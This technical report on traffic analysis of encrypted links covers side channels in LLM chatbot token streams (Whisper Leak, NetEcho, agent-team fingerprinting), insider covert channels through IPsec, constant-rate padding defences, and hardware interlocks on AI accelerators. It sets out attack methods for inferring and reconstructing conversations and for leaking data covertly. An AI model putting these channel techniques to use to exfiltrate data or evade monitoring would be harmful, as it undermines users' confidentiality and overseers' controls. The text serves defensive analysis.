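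Liu and colleagues are right that small leaks become serious with repetition. The error rate of an observer's best guess falls exponentially with the number of independent sessions of the same activity they watch. But the paper's claim that *n* sessions give *n* times the information of one cannot be right, because an observer choosing between two equally likely activities has only one bit to learn.

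### From a recording to a secret

The usual attack has three steps. First, the attacker runs the target application themselves and records the size, time and direction of each packet, so they know what activity produced each recording. They then train a classifier, a machine-learning program, to match traffic patterns to activities. Finally, they record a stranger's encrypted traffic and use the classifier to guess what activity produced it.

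Encrypted telephone calls were an early success for this method. Many internet telephone programs save bandwidth by compressing speech at a variable rate, with more bytes for complex sounds such as vowels than for simple ones such as "s". Encryption preserves the packet lengths, so their sequence roughly follows the sounds. In *Language Identification of Encrypted VoIP Traffic*, Wright, Ballard and colleagues (2007) used packet lengths to identify the language a caller was speaking. They built a profile of each language's typical packet lengths from recordings of 2,066 native speakers of 21 languages.

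Their classifier picked the right language out of 21 for 66% of speakers, compared with about 5% for random guessing. With only two languages to choose from, it was right 86.6% of the time. The following year the same group identified particular phrases within encrypted calls, with accuracy averaging about 50% and exceeding 90% for some phrases. The weakness comes from variable-rate compression, so a program that uses the same number of bytes for every fraction of a second avoids it. But many programs stop sending when their user is silent, which, as McCurley had noted, exposes the pauses in a conversation.

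### Encrypted chatbot traffic

Chatbots have a similar weakness. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and most services send the tokens to the user as they appear. TLS, the encryption that protects web traffic, adds a constant number of bytes to each message, so an eavesdropper can subtract that constant to get the length of each token, or of each group of tokens if the service sends several at once.

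McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether an eavesdropper could pick out conversations on one sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering. They wrote 100 versions of the question and put each one 100 times to each of 28 commercial models. They also asked 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They recorded the sizes of the encrypted pieces of each answer and the intervals between them, then trained three kinds of classifier on this data. They kept a fifth of the money-laundering questions out of the training, so the classifiers had to recognise the topic in new wordings.

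The researchers scored each classifier by the area under its precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic, and recall is the share of on-topic conversations that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and a random one would have scored about 50% here. McDonald and Bar Or write that scores were above 98% for 17 of the 28 models, but their table lists only 12 above 98% and 17 above 97%. The lowest score was 71%, for one of Amazon's models. Classifiers that used only sizes nearly always scored high, while those that used only timing averaged about 70%.

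The sensitive topic was common in the test that produced these scores, but an internet provider looking for it among real users would find it very rarely. McDonald and Bar Or therefore also projected their results to one sensitive conversation among 10,000 others. They estimated that, for 17 models, an eavesdropper could catch at least 20% of the sensitive conversations with no false alarms (100% precision).

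That projection is much less certain than it sounds. For several models, precision drops to 10.5% at 50% recall, which is what one false alarm among about 2,300 unrelated questions would give when scaled up to 10,000. The test therefore seems to have used about 2,300 unrelated questions, and "100% precision" means that the classifier wrongly flagged none of them. That result is also quite likely if the true false-alarm rate is one in several thousand. At one in 2,300, an eavesdropper watching 10,000 ordinary conversations would get about four false alarms and would catch the one sensitive conversation only a fifth of the time. The researchers warn that their figures are extrapolations. The experiment shows that the topic leaks, but it doesn't show that anyone could monitor a whole country for it.

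### What the providers did

The researchers began telling providers about the problem in June 2025. According to Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post about the same research, OpenAI added a field of random text, varying in length, to each piece of an answer, and Microsoft Azure later did the same. Mistral added a field with a similar effect, and xAI also deployed protections. Some other providers declined to change anything or did not reply.

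In McDonald and Bar Or's tests, the random text lowered the classifier's score for one Azure model from 97.5% to 92.9%. Sending tokens in groups of five lowered the score for an OpenAI model from 98.2% to 94.8%. Injecting fake packets lowered it from 98.1% to 93.3%, but typically doubled or tripled the traffic.

Microsoft considers the attack on Azure no longer a practical risk with the random text added. This may be true for rare topics, where even a slightly worse classifier produces far more false alarms. But the size of the improvement is uncertain, because the same kind of classifier had scored only 91.3% against the same Azure model in the main experiment, before any protection. Results from the two rounds of data collection therefore differed by more than the protection's measured effect.

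Protecting one link also does little to protect the next. In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) surveyed seven common ways of deploying a chatbot and found full protection in only one, the chatbots that large companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic host themselves. Many other companies build their own websites on these firms' models. Even if a model's provider groups or pads the tokens it sends to such a company, the company's website often passes them to the user one by one.

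To measure the leakage, Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers to sort medical and legal conversations into ten topics each. When they connected to GPT-4o directly, the service sent about two tokens at a time, and the classifiers identified the right topic for 73% of medical and 81% of legal conversations. A website built on a GPT model sent tokens one at a time, and accuracy there was higher, at 92% for medical and 89% for legal conversations.

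They then tried to recover the conversation itself. Their program first searches the attacker's own conversations for those with the most similar traffic. A language model uses these as a guide to write an answer that fits the observed lengths, and a second model generates a likely question. The attacker sends that question to the real chatbot, compares the new traffic with the victim's, and repeats the process with the best matches. Zhang and colleagues report recovering about 70% of the information in each conversation on average. The attacker needs access to the same application, and probably has to know roughly what its users talk about.

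The most detailed comparison of what leaks is *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, by Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026). They recorded 60,000 exchanges by putting each of 60 questions to each of ten models 100 times. They reduced each exchange to 168 statistics and trained a classifier to tell which model had answered. It was right 95.7% of the time, against 10% for guessing. Statistics about bursts, which are unbroken runs of packets in one direction, gave 94.2% accuracy on their own. The total volume of the answer was a much weaker clue, identifying the model only 23% of the time in a separate test.

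Volume revealed more about the kind of question. Requests for a summary had a median encrypted size of 1,388 bytes, while the medians for the other five categories were between 78 and 283 bytes. A classifier named the right category 52% of the time from the requests alone and 67% from the answers alone, compared with 17% for guessing. It most often confused programming with mathematics, two categories that tend to produce similar step-by-step answers.

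Pouryousef and colleagues also recorded teams of two to five AI agents, programs that call a language model repeatedly to carry out a job. A classifier given all of a team's traffic with its model could tell which of ten kinds of task the team was working on about 85% of the time. With only one agent's traffic, accuracy was still 66.5% or 78%, depending on how the team was organised. Accuracy was much lower, at 52%, when the researchers trained classifiers on one form of organisation and tested them on another. An attacker would therefore need to know something about how the victim's agents work together.

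Simple changes to how people use the models did not remove the leak. Adding extra instructions around each question lowered the accuracy of identifying the model from 93.2% to 69.5%. The researchers ran all the models on their own server and captured the traffic before it crossed the internet, so delays along the way would probably make the timing less informative on a real connection. Those delays would affect packet lengths less.

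All three chatbot studies examined one conversation, or one team of agents, at a time. An inline encryptor at a busy office would mix many users' packets in the same tunnel, and an observer would have to separate each user's packets before using any of these classifiers. The studies did not test the effect of this mixing, but it should protect a large office much more than a site with one user or a separate tunnel for every connection.

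### When the sender wants to leak

An untrusted sender and a partner can agree in advance on what each pattern means, so they need no classifier. Schulz and colleagues calculated that the channels open to an insider behind a standard IPsec device can carry at least 18.4 bits per outgoing packet. The priority mark, congestion mark and fragmentation flag account for nine bits, packet length for 8.4 and timing for at least one.

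On an ordinary Ethernet network, an insider can choose packet lengths between about 64 and 1,436 bytes after allowing for headers. ESP rounds the length up to a multiple of four bytes, so an observer can distinguish (1,436 − 64) ÷ 4 = 343 lengths, enough to encode log₂ 343 ≈ 8.4 bits per packet. For timing, Schulz and colleagues assumed only that the insider either delays a packet or does not, which gives one bit per packet. They cite earlier work that achieved 0.98 bits per packet this way over an intercontinental connection.

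A perfect censor on the bypass would therefore stop only about half of the leak. At 100,000 packets a second, the remaining 9.4 bits per packet come to 940,000 bits per second, more than the 600,000 that an unrestricted priority mark would carry. This is a calculation of what is possible, not a measurement of a working channel. For packet length, it is probably close to what a sender could achieve, because the network normally delivers packets with their lengths intact. Schulz and colleagues calculated that making all packets the same size and controlling their pace could cut the whole outward leak to about 0.6 bits per second.

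An attacker on the black side has fewer options for signalling inwards. Changing a packet's length would make it fail the integrity check, but the attacker can delay, drop or reorder packets. Delays and drops can each carry about one bit per packet. Schulz and colleagues calculated 3.67 bits per packet for reordering when the receiving encryptor tolerates packets up to 32 places out of order, although their summary table lists 6.58. Their total for inward channels, more than 20 bits per packet, is too high because it adds a figure in bits per second to figures in bits per packet and includes a priority mark that most devices discard on arrival.

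Volume alone is a far slower channel. Suppose the observer learns only how many packets passed each second, and the sender can choose any number from 0 to 100,000. The sender can then leak log₂ 100,001 ≈ 16.6 bits per second. At that rate, a 256-bit key would leak in about 15 seconds, but a 100-gigabyte file would take about 1,500 years.

### Timing at the physical layer

Ordinary computers control the timing of their packets only roughly, but specialised equipment can be much more precise. Lee, Wang and Weatherspoon (2014), in *PHY Covert Channels*, could adjust the gaps between packets by less than a microsecond because they controlled the physical layer, where data become electrical or optical signals. Software on ordinary computers cannot detect changes that small. With 1,518-byte packets at 1 gigabit per second, their covert channel could carry at most 81,913 bits per second, or about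 one bit per packet.

That maximum is the packet rate. Ethernet puts eight bytes in front of each packet, so a 1,518-byte packet takes up 1,526 bytes, or 12,208 bits, and a link carrying a billion bits per second can send about 81,913 of them per second. In tests across nine network hops and thousands of miles, fewer than 10% of the bits arrived wrong. If exactly 10% were wrong, and the errors were independent, the capacity would be 81,913 × (1 − *H*(0.1)), or about 43,000 bits per second. Lee and colleagues did not test the channel through an encryptor, which might blur the gaps between packets, but the network equipment along the nine hops did not blur them enough to stop the channel.

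This design is limited to one bit per packet because each gap has one of two meanings. A partner who can reliably tell 16 different gaps apart would receive four bits per packet. The number of gaps a partner can distinguish depends on the precision of the partner's clock and on how much the network disturbs the timing.

The amount of information leaked per second also grows with the packet rate, which an untrusted sender can raise on the same link by sending shorter packets.

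| Traffic | Packets per second | Capacity at one bit per packet | Time to leak a 100-gigabyte file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s, 1,518-byte packets | 82,000 | 82 kbit/s | 113 days |
| 1 Gbit/s, 64-byte packets | 1.5 million | 1.5 Mbit/s | 6 days |
| 100 Gbit/s, 1,518-byte packets | 8.2 million | 8.2 Mbit/s | 27 hours |
| 100 Gbit/s, 64-byte packets | 150 million | 150 Mbit/s | 1.5 hours |

A sender who relies on timing could not reach the last of these figures in practice, because packets on a completely full link have no gaps between them to adjust. Lee and colleagues sent their 1-gigabit stream over 10-gigabit equipment, so most of the line was idle.

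Clock precision also limits how much packet timing can leak. If the partner can time packets only to the nearest microsecond, and at most one packet starts in each microsecond, then timing reveals only whether a packet started in that microsecond. That is at most one bit per microsecond, or a million bits per second, however fast the link is. This limit does not apply to packet lengths, because the partner can read them without a precise clock. On very fast links, length is likely to be the bigger problem unless the encryptor makes all packets the same size.

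For packets of a given length, the leak is a fixed share of the traffic. At one bit per 1,518-byte packet, it is about one bit in every 12,000. Leaking a 100-gigabyte file would therefore take about 1.2 million gigabytes of ordinary traffic, and a faster link would reduce only the time needed. A 256-bit key would take just 256 packets, or about 390 kilobytes.

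## Hiding packet size and timing with padding and constant-rate tunnels

An encryptor can disguise a packet's length by adding filler, and can fill gaps in traffic with packets that contain only filler. Both use bandwidth, so much of the work on traffic-flow security has tried to find out how little filler is enough, and the amount needed has usually been more than people hoped.

### Padding and dummy packets

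ESP has two kinds of padding, and only one is much use for hiding packet lengths from an eavesdropper. The ordinary padding field, which aligns the packet, holds at most 255 bytes. A 40-byte acknowledgement with 255 bytes added is still easy to tell from a 1,500-byte piece of a file, so Kent advised against using that field to hide lengths. The standard provides separate traffic flow confidentiality padding for this, which can fill any room left in the packet. The sending encryptor adds this padding after the original packet and encrypts everything together. The receiving encryptor reads the original packet's length from its header, keeps that many bytes and discards the rest.

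The sending encryptor can hide idle periods by sending dummy packets. It marks each one with the protocol number 59, which means "no next header", in the encrypted trailer, and can fill the rest with random bytes. An observer on the black side cannot read the number, so the packet looks ordinary. The receiving encryptor decrypts the packet, finds the 59 and discards it. Every device that follows the standard must be able to send dummy packets, but the standard leaves their timing and number to the administrator.

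Kent thought the most secure choice was to make all packets the same size and send enough dummy packets to keep the rate constant. The objection was that a site with several security associations would have to reserve part of its bandwidth for each one. A busy association could then no longer use an idle one's bandwidth, and this sharing is the main attraction of sending data in packets.

Rounding packet lengths up adds less overhead. *The Dark Side(-Channel) of Mobile Devices*, a 2017 survey, describes schemes that pad each packet to the next multiple of 128 bytes, to the next power of two, or to the largest size the network allows. Rounding does little against an untrusted sender. Schulz and colleagues counted 343 distinguishable lengths, which carry 8.4 bits per packet. Rounding up to multiples of 128 leaves about 12 lengths, or 3.6 bits, and rounding up to powers of two leaves about six,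 or 2.6 bits. At 100,000 packets a second, 2.6 bits per packet is still about 260,000 bits per second. Only padding every packet to the same size reduces the leakage through packet length to zero.

### Why padding alone failed

Even that may not help much against an outsider. *Peek-a-Boo, I Still See You* (Dyer, Coull and colleagues, 2012) tested nine defences against website fingerprinting, in which an observer tries to work out which web page someone is visiting through an encrypted tunnel. The defences included padding of the kinds that IPsec and TLS allow. All nine failed against simple attacks that used coarse features of the traffic, such as total time and total bytes. An attacker could pick the right page out of 128 more than 80% of the time. Padding packets to the next power of two lowered one classifier's accuracy only from 97.2% to 96.6%.

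Padding does not hide how many packets a page needs, and most packets of a large page are already full, so there is little room to pad them.

Padding had looked much more effective in other experiments. *A Survey on Analyzing Encrypted Network Traffic of Mobile Devices* (2020) cites one in which padding each packet reduced a classifier's accuracy to 8%. Both results can be right, because some classifiers depend on exact packet lengths, while others use total bandwidth, burst size and overall time. Low accuracy from one classifier is therefore weak evidence that a defence works.

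*Rate-Distortion Function for Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Defense* (2026) gives the bandwidth overhead of several later, stronger defences. BuFLO, which sends packets of a fixed size on a fixed schedule, adds more than 100% to the traffic. Walkie-Talkie makes the browser and the website take turns sending, and adds about 31%. WTF-PAD adds less than 60% by putting dummy packets into the gaps between bursts, but a later classifier, Deep Fingerprinting, broke it. These figures come from web browsing and may not apply to an office tunnel with many users, whose traffic already overlaps.

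A constant rate does not work either if packet sizes still vary. *Classification of Encrypted IoT Traffic Despite Padding and Shaping* (2021) showed that traffic from household devices could still be classified when they sent packets at a fixed rate, with cover packets in the gaps and a random amount of padding on each packet. To see why, suppose one device sends 100-byte messages, another sends 300-byte messages, and each message gets 0 to 255 bytes of padding. Any packet shorter than 300 bytes must have come from the first device. Even without such a packet, an observer can tell the two devices apart by averaging the sizes of a few dozen packets.

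Traffic needs protection in both directions. According to *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2025), most schemes for household devices disguise only what the device sends, so an observer can infer the device's activity from the server's replies.

### Filling fixed-size packets

The obvious remedy is to send packets of one size at a constant rate in both directions. Doing this with ordinary ESP padding wastes a lot of bandwidth, because each outer packet can hold only one original packet. A 40-byte acknowledgement in a 1,500-byte outer packet, for example, needs about 1,400 bytes of filler.

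The IETF removed this restriction in 2023 with RFC 9347, *Aggregation and Fragmentation Mode for Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP)* (Hopps). The standard treats the original packets as one continuous stream of bytes and cuts it into equal pieces. A piece may contain several short packets, part of a long one, or the end of one packet and the start of the next.

The sending encryptor queues arriving packets. Each time its clock ticks, it takes enough bytes from the front of the queue to fill one outer packet. If the queue holds too few bytes, it fills the remaining space with padding, and if the queue is empty, it fills the whole space with padding. It then adds a short header in front, encrypts the header and contents together, and sends the packet.

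The header is normally four bytes long. Its important part is the block offset, a 16-bit count of the bytes the receiving encryptor must skip to reach the start of a new packet. Hopps gives an example with five original packets of 750, 750, 60, 240 and 3,000 bytes, and outer packets that each hold up to 1,400 bytes of data.

| Outer packet | Block offset | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | All of the first packet and 650 bytes of the second |
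| 2 | 100 | The last 100 bytes of the second packet, all of the third and fourth, and 1,000 bytes of the fifth |
| 3 | 2,000 | The next 1,400 bytes of the fifth packet |
| 4 | 600 | The last 600 bytes of the fifth packet and 800 bytes of filler |

The offset in the third outer packet is larger than the space available, so no new packet starts there and the receiving encryptor waits for more data.

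The receiving encryptor decrypts each outer packet and looks at the first four bits of each block inside. A 0 means filler, and a 4 or 6 means an IPv4 or IPv6 packet, because every IP packet begins with its version number. The packet's header also gives its length, so the format needs no extra labels. Once all the pieces of a packet have arrived, the encryptor joins them and sends the packet to the red side.

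For this to work, the pieces must travel in outer packets with consecutive sequence numbers. The sender may put packets containing only padding in between, which is useful if the next piece is not ready when a packet is due. The network may deliver packets out of order, so the receiver holds a few back to sort them. Hopps suggests a window of three packets when the administrator has no better information, and recommends a timer so that the receiver does not wait too long for a packet that never arrives.

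Losing one outer packet can destroy several original packets, whereas with ordinary ESP it usually destroys only one. If the network drops the second outer packet in the example, four of the five original packets are lost, because each had at least some bytes in it. The block offset in the fourth packet limits the damage by letting the receiver find where the next block starts and resume from there. A sender can also pad out an outer packet early to avoid splitting the next original packet, but this uses some extra bandwidth.

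The new format also closes most of the cleartext bypass. An outer packet may contain several original packets with different priority marks, so there is no obvious single mark to copy. By default the encryptor copies neither the priority mark nor the congestion mark to the outer packet, though an administrator can turn the copying of priority marks back on. It never copies the "don't fragment" flag. The encryptor can split a packet of any size, so it doesn't need to tell red-side computers the largest packet the route can carry, and that inward channel normally closes too.

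### A tunnel at 100 megabits per second

Suppose two offices set up such a tunnel at 100 Mbit/s, with outer packets of 1,500 bytes, or 12,000 bits. The encryptor sends 100,000,000 ÷ 12,000, or about 8,333 packets a second, which is one every 120 microseconds, whether or not there is data to send. With a common cipher, the headers and trailers take up 58 bytes of each packet and leave 1,442 for data, so the tunnel can carry at most 96.1 Mbit/s of the offices' traffic.

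The delay depends on how the traffic arrives. For simplicity, assume that every original packet is 1,442 bytes long, so that it exactly fills an outer packet, and that packets arrive independently at random times. If the tunnel is busy for a fraction *u* of its slots, the average wait in the queue is

120 ÷ 2(1 − *u*) microseconds.

| Traffic from the office | Headers | Filler | Total sent | Ordinary ESP would send | Average wait |
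|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9 Mbit/s | 96.1 Mbit/s | 100 Mbit/s | 0 | – |
| 10 Mbit/s | 3.9 Mbit/s | 86.1 Mbit/s | 100 Mbit/s | 10.4 Mbit/s | 67 microseconds |
| 90 Mbit/s | 3.9 Mbit/s | 6.1 Mbit/s | 100 Mbit/s | 93.4 Mbit/s | 0.94 milliseconds |

At 10% load the tunnel uses almost ten times as much bandwidth as ordinary ESP, but at 90% load it uses only about 7% more, so the relative overhead is much higher for an office that is usually quiet than for one that keeps its line busy. An idle tunnel still sends more than a terabyte a day in each direction.

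Neither wait in the table would bother an office worker, but real traffic comes in bursts and would often wait longer. If a one-megabyte file arrives all at once from a fast local network, the tunnel needs about 83 milliseconds to send it, compared with about eight on a gigabit line without the tunnel. The tunnel also needs a line slightly faster than its nominal rate, because Ethernet adds 38 bytes of framing and gaps to each packet. A 100 Mbit/s tunnel uses 102.5 Mbit/s, so it does not fit on a 100 Mbit/s port.

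Smaller outer packets would shorten the wait for the next slot. With 576-byte packets, slots would be only 46 microseconds apart, but headers would add about 11% to the original data instead of 4%.

Hopps compares the new format with ordinary ESP in which every packet is padded to the full 1,500 bytes. The last three columns give the share of a 10-gigabit Ethernet line left for user data.

| Original packet | Extra bytes, padded ESP | Extra bytes, RFC 9347 | Usable share, padded ESP | Usable share, RFC 9347 | Usable share, ESP without padding |
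|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bytes | 1,406 | 1.6 | 2.6% | 93.8% | 35.1% |
| 576 bytes | 870 | 23.2 | 37.5% | 93.8% | 88.6% |
| 1,442 bytes | 4 | 58.0 | 93.8% | 93.8% | 95.1% |
| 1,500 bytes | 1,500 | 60.3 | 48.8% | 93.8% | 95.3% |

Padded ESP is inefficient for 1,500-byte packets because the encryptor's headers make each one too large for a single outer packet, so each needs two. For very short packets, the new format carries far more data than unpadded ESP because many packets share one set of headers.

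However, the comparison understates the new format's overhead because it assumes that data are always waiting to fill the next packet, which leaves out the filler that a quiet tunnel sends. In the 100 Mbit/s example with 10 Mbit/s of traffic, the overhead is 900% of the original data, not 4%. The table is good evidence that the new format is better than padding packets one at a time, but estimating a tunnel's total overhead also requires knowing how busy the line is.

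### When the network is congested

A constant-rate tunnel can crowd out other traffic on a congested network. When a router along the path is overloaded, most computers reduce their sending rate, but the tunnel keeps filling the queue with what may be mostly padding. Hopps therefore allows a truly constant rate only where the user controls the whole path, and even there recommends a "circuit breaker" that shuts the tunnel down if heavy losses persist.

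Across the public internet, the tunnel must use a second mode that adjusts to congestion. The packets stay the same size, but the sending rate changes. The receiving encryptor reports how often packets are going missing, and the two devices measure how long a round trip takes. The sender then works out its rate from a standard formula, which is meant to give the tunnel about the same share of the line as an ordinary TCP connection:

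*X* = 1 / (*R* × (√(2*p*/3) + 12 × √(3*p*/8) × *p* × (1 + 32*p*²))).

Here *X* is the number of packets per second, *R* is the round-trip time in seconds and *p* is the rate of loss events. On a route with a 50-millisecond round trip and one loss event in every 1,000 packets, *X* is about 770 packets a second, or 9 Mbit/s. To sustain 100 Mbit/s on the same route, the tunnel could have only about one loss event in every 116,000 packets. A single tunnel for a whole office may therefore be very slow on a long-distance route that loses packets, because it gets only one connection's share of the bandwidth.

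An eavesdropper can see these changes in rate, but Hopps argues that they reveal nothing as long as the red side's traffic does not affect congestion on the route. This is mostly right, because the tunnel sends just as much when the office is idle as when it is busy, so the office's activity cannot directly slow the tunnel down.

The argument fails if the office also sends traffic outside the tunnel over the same line. On a busy day, the unprotected traffic would crowd the line and slow the tunnel. An observer further along the route, where only the tunnel's packets pass, could then tell busy days from quiet ones. A malicious program on the red side could cause the same slowdowns deliberately. Hopps recommends considering the constant-rate mode if the protected traffic would affect congestion predictably, but that mode requires control of the route.

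An attacker on the black side can also send signals to the red side by dropping packets until the tunnel slows, which red-side computers will detect. With congestion marks, the attacker could do this without dropping packets, because the receiving encryptor counts each marked packet as lost. Hopps recommends leaving those marks off by default for this reason.

### Changing the rate to suit the traffic

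Schulz and colleagues had built something similar about a decade earlier and tested the overhead of a constant rate on real machines. They modified the IPsec code in Linux to combine, split and pad packets, send them on a precise timer, and reset the header fields that an insider could use to leak data. Two ordinary PCs served as the encryptors, with a third between them to record the traffic.

Ordinary ESP carried 201 Mbit/s between the two sites. With every packet padded to 1,422 bytes and the line kept nearly full in both directions, throughput fell to 58 Mbit/s. Padding to 800 bytes instead gave 75 Mbit/s, probably because short acknowledgements wasted less space. The researchers concluded that a fully padded channel was unfit for practical use except on private lines. On a shared line, TCP slows down when it detects congestion, but the encryptor replaces the missing traffic with filler,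 so the congestion continues and TCP slows down further.

Their alternative was to let the encryptor follow demand, but only in coarse, infrequent steps. The encryptor can choose among 15 packet sizes and 250 packet rates, for a total of 3,750 modes. Each mode change uses a token, and tokens arrive at a fixed rate. When traffic rises, the encryptor uses tokens quickly to speed up before TCP treats the line as full. When traffic falls, it waits until it has saved a few tokens before slowing down. In a throughput test, this carried 169 Mbit/s with an overhead of about 24%.

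The sender can leak information through its choice of mode. If the mode changes every 20 seconds on average, the leak is log₂ 3,750 ÷ 20, or about 0.6 bits per second, which is the figure the researchers give. But they measured the 169 Mbit/s with one change every 10 seconds, which by the same formula leaks about 1.2 bits per second.

The formula also leaves out the timing of mode changes. The encryptor reviews its mode about five times a second and can save its tokens, so a sender might also be able to choose when each change happens, which would raise the ceiling for the 20-second setting to about 1 bit per second. In practice a sender could not control the modes so precisely, because the encryptor smooths its response to demand. Either way, it leaks far less than ordinary IPsec, which leaks 18.4 bits per packet.

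The added delay was more serious. Ordinary ESP completed 1,462 short exchanges a second, one after another, at about 0.7 milliseconds each. The version that followed demand completed 532, at about 1.9 milliseconds each. In a simulation of 60 to 80 people browsing the web, the delay grew long enough that users would notice it.

A constant-rate tunnel may still leak information through small timing errors. When the red side is busy, the encryptor's processor has more to do, and packets may leave very slightly late. Earlier researchers estimated that a malicious program could leak 0.16 bits per second this way. Schulz and colleagues programmed the encryptor to measure its timing errors and compensate for them. They believed this would remove the leak, but said that confirming it would need specialised equipment. An encryptor with a separate hardware clock for sending packets would probably avoid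 most of the problem.

For inbound signals, the researchers proposed sorting packets by sequence number before delivery, which would stop an attacker from using their order. Dropped packets are harder to handle because the receiving encryptor cannot restore them. It would instead shuffle the packets and drop a few more at random, so the attacker could influence how many packets were lost but not which ones. The researchers estimated that this would still let in up to 5 bits per second, and they did not build it.

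### Ethernet, Linux and military devices

A constant rate is easier to arrange on a single cable or a leased line than across the internet. MACsec, Ethernet's encryption standard, protects traffic between neighbouring devices but leaves frame sizes, timing and hardware addresses visible. IEEE's *MAC Privacy protection* (2023) describes an amendment to MACsec, 802.1AEdk, that places one or more whole frames, with padding, inside a larger encrypted frame.

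*MAC Privacy Protection Overview* (Fedyk and Seaman, 2022) describes two forms of MAC privacy protection. A "privacy frame" hides a frame's addresses and may round up its size, but is sent when the device has something to send. A "privacy channel" sends fixed-size frames at regular intervals, combining and splitting the user's frames to fill them, much as RFC 9347 does with packets. The design was intended for users who face determined, well-resourced adversaries. According to *MAC Privacy protection* (Seaman, 2022), these users would generally have fixed links with guaranteed bandwidth, so congestion would rarely be a problem.

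The administrator can choose a privacy frame, a privacy channel or no protection for each class of traffic. This flexibility can leak information, as can using separate tunnels for separate priorities. A 2020 IEEE draft warned that protecting only some traffic, or varying the size and priority of the outer frames, can reveal what the protected traffic is doing. The draft therefore allowed at most two privacy channels.

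Linux supports only part of the IPsec version. According to *AGGFRAG Mode / IP-TFS (RFC 9347)*, the documentation for the widely used IPsec program strongSwan, Linux has been able to combine and split packets in the new format since version 6.14, and strongSwan has supported this since version 6.0.2. But the Linux kernel does not yet send packets at a constant rate or pad small ones to a fixed size. Turning on the "iptfs" setting therefore gives a user the new format's efficiency without most of its protection against traffic analysis.

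Such a user may be worse off than before in one respect, because strongSwan does not allow the new mode together with the older ESP padding. The connection also falls back automatically to an ordinary tunnel if the other encryptor does not support the new mode. Combining packets hides some information by itself, but an observer can still see when the office is busy. In strongSwan's example, four pings sent in quick succession cross the network as one encrypted packet, and so do the four replies.

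Little is public about traffic-flow security in HAIPE devices. The data sheet for a very common one, General Dynamics' *TACLANE-Micro (KG-175D)* (2023), lists the version of the HAIPE standard it follows but no traffic-flow security feature. It specifies a maximum delay of 59 microseconds for the shortest packets. A device that filled a 100 Mbit/s line with 1,500-byte packets at a constant rate would exceed that limit, since some packets would wait about 120 microseconds for the next slot. The figure therefore probably describes normal operation without a constant rate. The device could still have a constant-rate mode, and classified or restricted documents may well describe one.

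The term "traffic-flow security" can also mislead. Viasat advertises that buyers can upgrade its KG-142 Ethernet encryptor to "Enhanced-Traffic Flow Security", but doesn't explain what that involves. Defense Advancement, a defence equipment site, says one of the product's modes adds traffic-flow security "by protecting red network headers". That hides the addresses of the computers behind the encryptor, but not necessarily the size or timing of what they send. A buyer would have to ask whether the product hides those too.

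### What a constant rate still exposes

Even a perfect constant-rate tunnel leaves the addresses on its outer packets readable, so an observer can see which two sites it connects. If an organisation has ten sites and runs tunnels only between some of them, the observer can map which sites work together. Hiding this pattern would require tunnels between every pair of sites, or a relay that all the traffic passes through.

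The observer can also see when the tunnel starts and stops. If an administrator turns it on for an operation and off afterwards, the observer learns how long the operation lasted. Running the tunnel all year avoids this leak. If the encryptor opens tunnels automatically when a red-side computer has something to send, a malicious program can send the observer a message by opening and closing them.

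The chosen rate also leaks information about the owner. Few organisations would pay for a 10-gigabit tunnel if they needed only 10 megabits, so the rate gives a rough upper limit on the site's traffic. A later increase suggests that the site's work has grown.

Owners are tempted to lower the rate at night. *TARANET* (2018), a design for anonymous communication, does this on a schedule agreed in advance. It sets the rate for each part of the day from the usual traffic at that time on earlier days, plus a margin. Current traffic doesn't affect the rate, so an observer learns only the site's general habits. But a patient insider could leak data by sending a lot of traffic one day to raise the rate the next. If the schedule had 10 possible rates for each hour, the insider could leak at most 3.3 bits an hour. At that rate, leaking a 256-bit key would take a little over three days.

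Any field that the encryptor copies from the red side remains a covert channel. If the administrator of the 100 Mbit/s tunnel let the encryptor copy priority marks, an insider could send up to 50,000 bits per second through them.

*Enhanced Encapsulating Security Payload (EESP)* (Klassert, Antony and Hopps, 2026), a draft successor to ESP, proposes another such field, a session number that can depend on the traffic inside. The number would help a busy encryptor divide its work among processors and help the network give some traffic better service. But equipment without the key can use the number only if it is sent unencrypted, and then an eavesdropper can also use it to sort the packets.

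## Where a gate would sit on an accelerator link and what would stay readable

An AI accelerator, such as NVIDIA's H100, is a chip designed for the arithmetic that AI models need. Large models run on many accelerators, which exchange data constantly over three main kinds of link. PCIe connects an accelerator to its server's main processor. NVLink, NVIDIA's own, much faster link, connects accelerators within a server or rack. Ethernet connects servers across a data centre. Designers of a gate for these links have the same problem as designers of network encryptors, because the equipment beyond the gate still has to read some of the traffic.

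### The interlock

The most developed proposal for such a gate is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee that Petrie and Aarne describe. Its two main parts are a guarantee processor, which checks that the chip's work follows agreed rules, such as a limit on the computation in one training run, and a secure enclosure, which protects the hardware from tampering. In the strongest version, the guarantee processor controls an "interlock", a component that all data and instructions must pass through to reach the chip. The interlock can log or block this traffic, and it encrypts whatever leaves the enclosure.

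This is a design, not a product. The one prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention measures power consumption and does not sit on a data path. They wanted the system ready for large-scale use by 2027, but estimated that new chips with built-in gates would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace ungated chips at the frontier, counting from when a manufacturer starts work.

An interlock can treat the accelerator as a black box, so its builders do not need to understand or trust the chip's internals. The interlock also shows how chips work together. A single accelerator in a huge training run appears to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication, and only the traffic between chips reveals the size of the job.

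Petrie and Aarne consider putting the interlock on the accelerator chip, on a small chip beside it, in the memory, or in a separate relay or switch. The closer the interlock is to the accelerator, the more data it has to handle. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes a second with its memory, compared with 900 over NVLink and 128 over PCIe.

A retrofit could use the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the data centre. Modern cards can encrypt about 100 gigabytes a second, and a third party could replace one without the chip maker's help. Amazon already uses its own cards as a security boundary between virtual machines. But large cloud companies have their own network hardware and protocols, which would be expensive to replace.

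A network card also handles only the traffic that leaves through it. Accelerators joined by NVLink can do a lot of work together without using the card, so the secure enclosure would have to surround the whole group, with the network cards as the only exits. In NVIDIA's largest systems, the group is a rack of 72 chips. Petrie and Aarne allow for enclosures of this size, but having more chips inside makes it more likely that one will need a repair that requires opening the enclosure. An attacker who breaks in also gets many chips at once.

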